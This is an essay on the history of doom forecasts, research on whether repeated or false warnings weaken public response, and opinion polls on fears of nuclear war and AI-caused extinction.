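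The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of power and banking. Some families stockpiled food, while governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. A few systems failed on the day, including one that processed images from American spy satellites. A faulty program in Sheffield also gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results from a Down's syndrome test.

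Critics noted that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent much less on fixing the Y2K bug and also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the money spent by other countries was wasted. But Italy and Russia depended less on computers, and they used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Programmers had also found and corrected many faults, so at least part of the problem was real.

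On 21 December 2012 a cycle of about 5,100 years ended in the ancient Maya calendar, and writers of popular books took this to mean the end of the world. Scholars of the Maya said that the calendar simply began another cycle. In an Ipsos poll of 21 countries in spring 2012, about one person in ten agreed that the calendar marked the end of the world that year. NASA answered thousands of anxious questions, and police restricted access to a mountain in the French Pyrenees where believers hoped to be safe, though reporters there outnumbered them.

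### How such fears fade

Landau-Taylor sees a common pattern in fears of technological doom. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. When the catastrophe hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest because they are tired of waiting, rather than because anyone has refuted the argument.

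The historical record allows a rough check of this theory of doom fatigue. The dates below are approximate because fears have no official beginning or end.

| Fear | Widespread from | Subsided by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air war ending civilisation | 1918 | 1939 | The war came |
| Fallout from weapons tests | 1954 | Mid-1960s | A treaty moved most tests underground |
| Mass famine | 1968 | About 1980 | Harvests rose and birth rates fell |
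| Superpower nuclear war | About 1980 | About 1990 | The Cold War ended |
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1985 | Mid-1990s | A treaty phased out the chemicals |
| Y2K | About 1997 | January 2000 | Programmers made repairs and the date passed |

Most of these fears lasted well under twenty years, and each subsided after an event relevant to the danger. The lull in nuclear fear after 1963 is closer to what Landau-Taylor describes, because the arsenals kept growing while attention fell. But Boyer attributed the lull to people feeling safer and having other things to protest about. Global warming may be a better example. Landau-Taylor thinks people have lost interest since about 2021, more than thirty years after the issue became prominent. Repeated surveys would be needed to show that they have, and that weariness is the reason.

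He is convincing about how caveats disappear as a warning spreads, but less convincing about which warnings failed. He counts *The Limits to Growth* (1972) among the failures, but it placed the limits within a hundred years, so its deadline has not passed. He says that the predicted poisoning of the environment was averted because wealthy countries required industry to clean up. By that account, people solved the problem, perhaps partly because someone had warned them. He dismisses nuclear winter partly because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than models had predicted. The smoke did leave sooner, but Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that sunlight had first heated it and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres, much as the nuclear winter models require.

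### "Every past doom failed"

The usual inference from this history is that the next forecast of doom will fail as well. In its careful form, it is an argument from a reference class. You group the new forecast with similar ones and use their success rate as a starting estimate. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a number even when there have been no successes:

chance that the next forecast is right = 1 ÷ (number of past failures + 2)

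After 50 failed forecasts, the formula gives the next one about a 2 per cent chance of being right. If that forecast is of human extinction, 2 per cent would still mean 160 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive, so even this version of the argument wouldn't justify ignoring it. But the formula assumes that the forecasts are alike, and a failed forecast based on a misreading of the Maya calendar is not evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons.

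The list of failures also depends on who compiles it. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, a long thread which argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it had turned out to be safe. He replied that everyone already knows some fears prove groundless, so one more example from a person who went looking for it is hardly evidence. Dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, are as easy to list. To support the argument, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has made that count.

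Alexander applies the same standard to his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this story a useful warning against overconfidence about AI, but he admits that it is also a single example and proves about as little as the coffee example does.

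Extinction poses a further difficulty because only survivors can look back. Suppose 1,000 planets each face ten dangers in turn. If each danger has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 349 planets survive. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, about 990 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find ten warnings and no extinction. Survival may still be some evidence of safety, because more planets survive in the safer case, but philosophers disagree about whether observers can reason this way. Even if they can, surviving ten dangers favours the lower risk by less than three to one.

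This point applies only to events that would leave nobody to record them, though people sometimes stretch it further. Plenty of people would have survived to report a famine that killed 500 million or a war that destroyed a dozen cities, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence about how likely they are. The decades without nuclear use are therefore some evidence that the risk is not high, though they can't rule out a risk of half a per cent a year.

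Some forecasts failed because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut production. A NASA-led team has since estimated that without controls, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Avoiding that loss doesn't make the warning wrong. But any failed forecaster can claim that the warning worked, even when it didn't. Ehrlich's defenders can't easily claim this, because he had written that it was too late to prevent the famines.

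Near misses are also evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and a record of outcomes alone omits them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a fault. But near misses are ambiguous evidence. This one shows that a false alarm could reach the people who advised on a launch, and also that someone stopped it. Nobody knows how many other safeguards would have had to fail for a launch to happen.

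The record does support distrust of dates. Forecasts that took an exact day from scripture or a calendar have always failed, and Baldwin and Ehrlich, who had real evidence, underestimated how well societies endure and adapt. That should count against confident claims that AI will destroy humanity by a particular year. Some forecasts are less definite than they look. Landau-Taylor reports that *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario, added a note saying that 2027 had been its team's most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If those years pass without human-level AI, the team's timing will have been wrong. Whether such systems would be dangerous is a separate question, and Landau-Taylor himself says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

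### AI warnings as religion and as marketing

Many critics think AI warnings reveal more about the people who give and enjoy them than about AI. In The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a columnist attributes them to an educated elite with an endless appetite for "secular millenarianism". The columnist argues that AI alarm took over when climate alarm lost its audience, and that the proposed remedies conveniently create jobs on committees and in think tanks. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, writes of people sitting around waiting for "the AI rapture". *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes the current mood as the return of an earlier panic.

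Warnings of AI catastrophe have real similarities to millenarian beliefs. In Landau-Taylor's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of the early AI pessimists, describes a future in which superhuman AI either exterminates humanity or, if its designers succeed completely, creates a permanent utopia. Landau-Taylor also says that modern believers in technological doom resemble millenarians psychologically. But millenarians looked forward to the end because they expected to be saved, while someone who expects AI to kill everybody has no such consolation. People who expect AI to end disease and poverty within a few years are more like millenarians, though critics of "doomers" seldom make that comparison.

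Even if the likeness holds, it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. People who find meaning in a cause may exaggerate it, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully rather than dismiss them. Many people in the 1930s and 1980s feared war with something like religious intensity, and both decades had real grounds for fear.

Some people suspect that the warnings are marketing because leaders of AI companies give them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, telling a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Such warnings imply that the product is powerful, which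 appeals to investors. The Spectator Australia's columnist points out that large companies could also afford strict regulation more easily than new rivals could.

Marketing may explain some of what AI executives say about the danger, but not the warnings as a whole. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could improve themselves beyond human control, long before there was anything to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Companies with a dangerous product have more often denied the danger, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Altman and others to found their companies. If so, the warnings did promote the industry, though Yudkowsky hardly intended it.

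News coverage also causes some of the alarm. In *VET*, a framework for analysing how people talk about AI, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) notes that some signatories of the 2023 statement may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near. She worries that such stories lead the public to overestimate unlikely events and reject useful applications of AI. She also cites the person who attacked Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. If executives did mean their warnings as advertising, they misjudged part of the audience. Capital Brief's contributor says the executives are baffled that people have taken them at their word.

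## Whether repeated warnings wear people out

The history of past fears shows when alarm faded, but not whether people had grown tired of the subject, felt safer or found something else to worry about. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested these explanations more directly by measuring attention, belief, worry and action separately.

### Cancelled shocks and salted roads

Most research on false alarms goes back to *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book on his laboratory experiments. He told people to expect painful shocks and then cancelled them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. He also varied the timing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored trust.

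Laboratory conditions are unusually likely to produce the false-alarm effect because the same person gives every warning, the warnings come close together, and participants have little else to judge them by. Outside the laboratory, someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and paid a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, which sometimes gave false alarms by recommending salt on nights that stayed above freezing. People made worse decisions when the aid gave very many false alarms, consistent with the cry wolf effect, but also when it gave very few. Slightly lowering the false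 alarm rate made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

Stating a probability may protect a forecaster's credibility, because a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of frost is not wrong if no frost comes. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a University College London briefing note, Mackie (2023) compares a warning to fire insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house didn't burn down.

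Failing to warn also reduces trust, but it affects behaviour in the opposite way from false alarms. Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues ran an online experiment in which people saw ten seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection against an extreme season. According to Nautilus, people whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not they had received a warning, because they no longer believed the reassuring forecasts.

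### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes provide the largest real-world test, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service calculates

false-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected death toll was 12 to 29 per cent higher and its expected number of injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, other things being equal. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent. This is the most serious evidence for the false-alarm effect because it concerns deaths rather than questionnaire answers.

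But deaths are an indirect measure of whether people ignored a warning. Black and Ashley note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter acknowledged having no direct evidence about credibility. The ratio also depends on somebody seeing the tornado. Black and Ashley found that the mid-South has more tornado warnings than reported tornadoes, and suggest that darkness, forests and hills hide some tornadoes there. Tornadoes at night are also particularly deadly, because people are asleep and more of them are at home in flimsy housing. The same conditions could therefore raise both the recorded ratio and the death toll without anyone losing faith in warnings. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other influences on casualties, but such adjustments are seldom complete.

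For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 places between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. They estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent and of taking shelter by about 39 per cent.

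But the respondents didn't seem to know about the false alarms. Asked how frequent they were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than others. The villagers in the fable stay at home because they remember being fooled, so there must be another explanation for a false-alarm effect among people who haven't noticed the false alarms.

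The counties may have differed in some other way. With only 17 places, the study could compare at most 17 different ratios, however many people answered the telephone. The events also differed. Some were violent tornadoes, two were false alarms, and one was a tornado in the Bronx that came without a warning. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

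A larger survey, reported by Lim, Liu and Egnoto in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect among about 4,000 residents of 12 south-eastern states in 2016. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings it had received predicted whether people reported taking protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, perhaps because people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

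These residents also thought warnings were far more accurate than they are. On average they guessed that 39 per cent were false alarms, when the average for their counties was about 87 per cent. To explain why they had not acted on a warning, 1,341 people said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 868 said a previous experience had suggested they were safe, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. The second answer is compatible with a false-alarm effect, but someone who had sat out a real tornado unharmed could equally have given it.

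The survey mostly compares high false-alarm ratios with very high ones, because about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm. LeClerc and Joslyn found that small differences in the rate hardly matter, so the effect could still appear between a system that is usually right and one that is usually wrong. The casualty figures suggest that false alarms do some harm, but there is little evidence that Americans have consciously stopped believing tornado warnings.

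Warnings may also be less effective when they come early. In earlier work that Black and Ashley summarise, Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings given up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties. Longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decided that nothing was going to happen.

### A missile alert and a dam siren

On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false alert to phones across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to correct it. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed people who had received the alert. Most had looked for confirmation instead of taking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Respondents also said they would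 be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, so their distrust seems to have applied mainly to missile alerts rather than to warnings in general. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so people with strong feelings about the alert may be overrepresented.

Twitter posts from that day show a similar loss of trust. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues sorted 14,530 of them by theme in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*. In the first 38 minutes, people mostly tried to take in the news, pass it on and check it. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only after the correction. The University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes an analysis of 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people, some of whom remained more anxious than usual for at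 least two days. So a false alarm can leave people both less trusting and more frightened. None of these studies could test how people would respond to a second missile alert.

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam. Between 2020 and 2024, the siren meant to warn of a dam collapse went off by mistake eight times. The first time, residents fled and jammed the roads. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident, who had expected to die in the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether the siren was real, but the director of the senior centre said the alarms had left the centre better prepared. Interviews in one town are weak evidence, but Carnation's siren is closer to the fable of the boy who cried wolf than tornado warnings are, because all eight alarms were false,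 whereas about a quarter of tornado warnings are correct.

In a briefing note, Mackie draws a similar distinction between single and repeated false alarms, and says that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond as readily to the next one. Weather forecasters can give that explanation after a storm turns away, but an undated warning of nuclear war or AI catastrophe never reaches a point when anyone can explain what went wrong.

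### Warnings that stay true

Even accurate warnings can become tedious when repeated. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement rose with the first few repetitions, then fell as listeners became bored and thought of more objections. Because agreement rose at first, the result is not an argument for campaigners to stay silent.

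Cigarette packets provide a much longer test of repeated warnings. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day may take out the packet about 7,000 times a year. In a study published in 2009, Ron Borland and colleagues surveyed smokers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States over five years. The warnings lost some of their effect as they became familiar, but Canada's pictures of diseased mouths and lungs kept their effect better than Britain's text. Changing the warning also helped, at least for a while.

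Smokers who notice a warning less may still act on it. In a study reported in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to have either picture warnings or the usual text on their packets for four weeks. Forty per cent of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of the text group. Participants had presumably heard for years that smoking kills, so a familiar fact in a new form could still change behaviour. The study was too short to show how long the effect lasts, and quitting, unlike preventing a war, is something a person can decide to do alone.

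### Whether worry runs out

People may lose concern about a danger because other worries displace it, rather than because they tire of it. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for dealing with bad events. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies environmental decisions, later applied this idea to risk and called it the "finite pool of worry". It implies that a new fear should displace an old one even when the old danger is as great as ever. Weber cited Argentine farmers, who seemed to worry less about climate risks as they worried more about political ones, and vice versa.

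Covid-19 provided a stronger test, because it gave people a large new worry without making climate change any less dangerous. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than covid-19.

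The same people answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain the result. But two surveys 14 months apart could miss a short dip in the first weeks of the pandemic. Climate protests also received heavy coverage in Britain during 2019, so concern may have risen after the first survey and fallen back by the second.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry separately. As attention to covid-19 increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. This helps explain the common observation that people stop talking about a subject during a crisis and return to it afterwards with much the same opinions. It also means that counts of news stories or internet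 searches are a poor measure of concern.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Severe personal hardship may reduce worry about distant dangers even though reading about another distant danger does not. Critics of AI doom make a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Researchers have tested this claim using headlines.

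### How attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of public attention in a 1972 essay about the environment. In his "issue-attention cycle", a problem first exists without much public notice. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem. Next they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and interest gradually declines. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the alarm, and the agencies and laws created during the period of enthusiasm keep operating. The United States, for example, founded its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and kept it after the excitement subsided.

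Downs attributed the decline to some people getting bored, others becoming discouraged, and others feeling threatened by the problem and pushing it out of their minds. He didn't expect every issue to follow the cycle, but thought it most likely when most people did not suffer much from the problem, when its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and when it was no longer exciting. Nuclear war and AI catastrophe meet the first condition as long as they have not happened.

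The cycle is hard to test because Downs did not say how long each stage should last. Almost any rise and fall in attention will fit, and a second rise can count as a new cycle. Concern about AI rose in 2026, more than a decade after well-known scientists and executives began warning that it could destroy humanity. A simple theory of weariness would not predict this rise, but the cycle can account for it as the stage of alarmed discovery.

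### Avoiding the news

Some people deliberately avoid bad news. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences every year. In its 2025 survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, 40 per cent said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. The figure ranged from 11 per cent in Japan to 63 per cent in Bulgaria. Avoiders could choose more than one reason, and these were the main ones.

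| Reason for avoiding the news | Share of avoiders (%) | Approximate share of everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It has a bad effect on my mood | 39 | 16 |
| The amount of news wears me out | 31 | 12 |
| There is too much about war and conflict | 30 | 12 |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20 | 8 |

The last column multiplies each share by 40 per cent. About one person in eight therefore avoids the news because there is too much of it, and about one in twelve because it leaves them feeling powerless. These groups are large, but not large enough to show that the public as a whole is exhausted. "Sometimes" may also only mean switching off an evening bulletin, and the survey asked about news in general, which includes a lot of politics and crime.

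People who avoid the news may still believe it. Those who say a story ruins their mood presumably take it seriously. Another Reuters Institute survey found that the share of British people who often or always avoided the news rose from 15 per cent in mid-April 2020 to 22 per cent about a month later. Most people in Britain were still following the pandemic rules at the time.

### Pandemic fatigue

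In March 2020 British officials suggested that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Mackie had described in *Deaf Ears* (2016) how fear of "warning fatigue" can tempt authorities to delay a warning or play down a danger. Belief in fatigue can therefore lead to deaths even if the public isn't tired of warnings.

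In a 2021 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Anna Petherick and colleagues analysed surveys from 14 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Over the course of 2020, people gradually kept less distance from one another but wore masks more. If they had stopped listening to warnings, they would have given up both. Distancing means not seeing friends and gets harder as months pass, while wearing a mask is easy and becomes a habit, so how hard a precaution is to keep up seems to matter more than how often people have heard the advice.

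Average compliance can stay high even if a minority gives up. Liam Wright, Andrew Steptoe and Daisy Fancourt followed about 50,000 British adults through the first year of the pandemic. Most reported high compliance throughout, but roughly one in seven belonged to a group whose compliance fell noticeably going into the second wave. The participants were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and were probably more conscientious than the country as a whole. Even so, fatigue should have lowered their compliance from where it started, and for most it did not.

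Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021 and found that reported fatigue grew over time and under stricter rules. Fatigue was also associated with lower trust in government and more support for protests. It may therefore have political effects before it changes behaviour. But this was fatigue with restrictions, and few warnings of nuclear war or AI catastrophe have involved asking the public to give up anything comparable.

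### Fear and helplessness

Campaigners often worry that frightening people will paralyse them. The most widely used theory is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* summarises. In this model, people judge how severe a threat is, how likely it is to affect them, whether the recommended response works, and whether they can carry it out. People who feel threatened deal with the danger if they feel capable, but if they feel helpless they deal with their fear instead, for instance by denying the threat or thinking about something else.

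Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments on fear-based messages in a 2015 meta-analysis covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. They measured effects as

d = (average with the frightening message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

and found an average d of 0.29 across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would score higher about 58 per cent of the time. Messages that also told people they could do something about the danger had about twice the effect of those that did not (0.43 against 0.21).

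The second figure counts against at least the strong form of Witte's model, which predicts that frightening messages without such reassurance will backfire. On average, those messages still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear reliably made things worse. They also found that fear worked better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for actions people have to keep repeating.

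Most of these experiments concerned health, and they generally compared people shortly after a single message. They are good evidence that one frightening message seldom stops people from acting, but they can't show the effect of repeated messages. A typical health message also recommends something that protects the person who does it, whereas individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from nuclear war.

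Climate change is a closer comparison. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2024. One message was a gloomy account of the damage climate change is doing. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. People searched screens of digits for particular numbers, and each page they completed paid for planting a real tree.

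The gloomy message raised willingness to share information by about 12 per cent, more than any other message. But people who read it did less of the tree-planting task than the control group. They were evidently still paying attention and wanted others to hear about the problem, so their lower effort doesn't show that they had stopped listening.

The drop in tree planting after the gloomy message may not be a sign of despair either. None of the 11 messages increased the number of trees planted, and several others also reduced it. People who had already worked through a message may have had less patience for a dull task than the control group. Some may also have felt they had done their part by sharing. To separate these explanations from helplessness, the researchers would have needed to show that people who felt more powerless after reading the gloomy message also planted fewer trees.

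### The claims compared

The last column gives the strength of the evidence for the result beside it, not for the claim.

| Claim | What people would lose | Best test | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms make people ignore later warnings | Belief and action | Tornado casualties (Simmons and Sutter) and residents' reports (Trainor and colleagues; Lim and colleagues) | More deaths where false alarms are common, but the surveys conflict | Mixed |
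| Repeating a true warning weakens it | Attention and persuasion | Five years of surveys of smokers (Borland and colleagues) | Partial decline, slower for pictures | Moderate |
| A new danger drives out attention to an old one | Attention | Climate change during covid-19 (Sisco and colleagues) | Attention fell | Moderate |
| A new danger drives out worry about an old one | Worry | The same British residents before and during covid-19 (Evensen and colleagues) | Little or no fall | Moderate, with some contrary studies |
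| Public interest fades in a regular cycle | Attention | None that could clearly refute it | Fits many issues after the fact | Weak |
| People avoid distressing news | Attention | Reuters Institute survey, 2025 | 40 per cent avoid news at least sometimes | Strong for how many, weaker for why |
| People tire of taking precautions | Action | Panel of 50,000 British adults (Wright and colleagues) | Most kept going, and about one in seven slipped | Fairly strong, though self-reported |
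| Frightening messages paralyse people | Action | Meta-analysis of 248 samples (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | A small effect in the intended direction | Strong for single messages, untested for long campaigns |
| Gloom about a shared problem reduces effort | Action | Experiment in 63 countries (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | More sharing, less work on a costly task | Moderate for the effect, weak for the reason |

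## Polls on nuclear war and AI: belief, worry and priority

Someone fixated on a catastrophe would think it likely, worry about it and put it ahead of other problems. Pollsters have measured all three for nuclear war and AI. When a question names the danger, a large share of Americans say it is real and worries them, but few bring it up when asked what matters most.

### Nuclear war in Cold War polls

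Since the 1930s Gallup has regularly asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers don't read out a list of options, so people have to think of an answer themselves. In 1986 Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examined why only a small minority named nuclear war, even though much of the public expressed worry about it when a question mentioned it.

The wording of the open question may be partly responsible, since a war that hasn't started is arguably not a problem the country faces now. But naming a problem also makes it look more important, as Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed in an experiment published in 1987. They chose four problems that hardly anyone was mentioning at the time: energy shortages, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. About 2 per cent of people who got the open question named one of them. When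 other people got a list of the four, about 60 per cent picked from it, even though they could name a different problem.

The open question is also biased, because people tend to name whatever is in the news or costing them money that month. They may care a good deal about a danger and still not think of it on the telephone. Answers to the two kinds of question are better treated as rough upper and lower limits on concern.

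Reviews of Cold War polls describe a public that was concerned about nuclear war but not obsessed with it. Tom Smith's 1988 review of polls on nuclear anxiety covers the rise in concern during the arms race of the early 1980s. The psychologist Susan Fiske concluded in 1987 that the typical American thought a nuclear war would destroy almost everything, but seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Doom fatigue is a poor explanation for this, because these people had never worried much in the first place.

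### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors in the surrounding towns die of radiation sickness. Peace campaigners hoped it would turn the public against President Reagan's nuclear build-up, and some of his supporters feared it would. Researchers prepared to survey people before and after the broadcast.

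National polls found little change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was, or in their support for Reagan's policies. William Adams and his colleagues called the results "unexpected" in the title of their paper. Smaller studies did find that people who had seen the film thought about nuclear war more and were less confident that they would survive one.

The result does not fit well with the simplest version of availability, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. Showing 100 million people the same vivid pictures on one evening should have raised their estimates. Most of them probably expected a nuclear war to be horrific already, and the film offered no information about its probability. The autumn had also been frightening. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and a truck bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in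 Beirut in October. Weeks of publicity may also have produced some of the film's effect before the first interviews.

Polls also can't detect any effect the film had on President Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Historians disagree about how much it influenced his later interest in disarmament.

### What people say they are afraid of

Fear of nuclear war reappeared in polls after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022 the American Psychological Association reported that 69 per cent of adults worried that the invasion would lead to nuclear war. The longest regular record of such fears comes from Chapman University in California, which has surveyed Americans almost every year since 2014. Each survey covers about 1,000 to 1,200 people, according to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025). The table gives some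 results from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Fear | Afraid or very afraid in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1 |
| People I love becoming seriously ill | 58.9 |
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 53.7 |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9 |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2 |
| Terrorism | 42.0 |
| Becoming seriously ill | 41.2 |
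| Dying | 28.6 |
| Catching influenza | 19.3 |
| Flying | 17.7 |

These figures only partly support the familiar claim that people fear the wrong things. More Americans feared Russian nuclear weapons than feared becoming seriously ill, and nearly three times as many feared those weapons as feared influenza, which together with pneumonia kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. But more people feared a loved one's illness than feared Russian weapons, and flying, a standard example of exaggerated fear, came near the bottom of the list.

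Respondents also seem to use "afraid" to mean several things. Nearly twice as many people said they were afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons as said they were afraid of dying. Many were probably expressing disapproval or concern about the state of the world rather than fear for their own safety, which would also explain why corrupt officials come first every year. Small differences in wording matter too, as "terrorist attack" scored eight points higher than "terrorism".

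Fear of ordinary hazards can change faster than fear of dramatic ones. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), the share of Americans afraid of being unemployed rose from 30.1 to 44.6 per cent in a year. Fear of becoming seriously ill barely changed, and fear of biological warfare stayed at about 52 per cent.

### AI among the ways the world could end

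In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about AI. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI, the lowest share for any named threat (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*). Only 9 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, but 22 per cent thought so within 50 years.

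The pollster YouGov asks a similar question but lets people pick up to three causes. In 2023, 17 per cent included AI and 55 per cent included nuclear war (Rethink Priorities, 2024). With three choices instead of one, AI's share is about four times as high, while nuclear war's is only a third higher. Many people evidently regard AI as a plausible second or third candidate. The lists of threats also differed, so the comparison is rough.

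By August 2025, the figure for AI had hardly changed. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 per cent of 1,128 adults chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change, 26 per cent a pandemic, 22 per cent an asteroid and 16 per cent AI. A zombie apocalypse got 3 per cent and an alien invasion 2 per cent. A few people in any poll will tick nearly anything, as a joke or by mistake, so Rethink Priorities' 4 per cent for AI was not far above noise.

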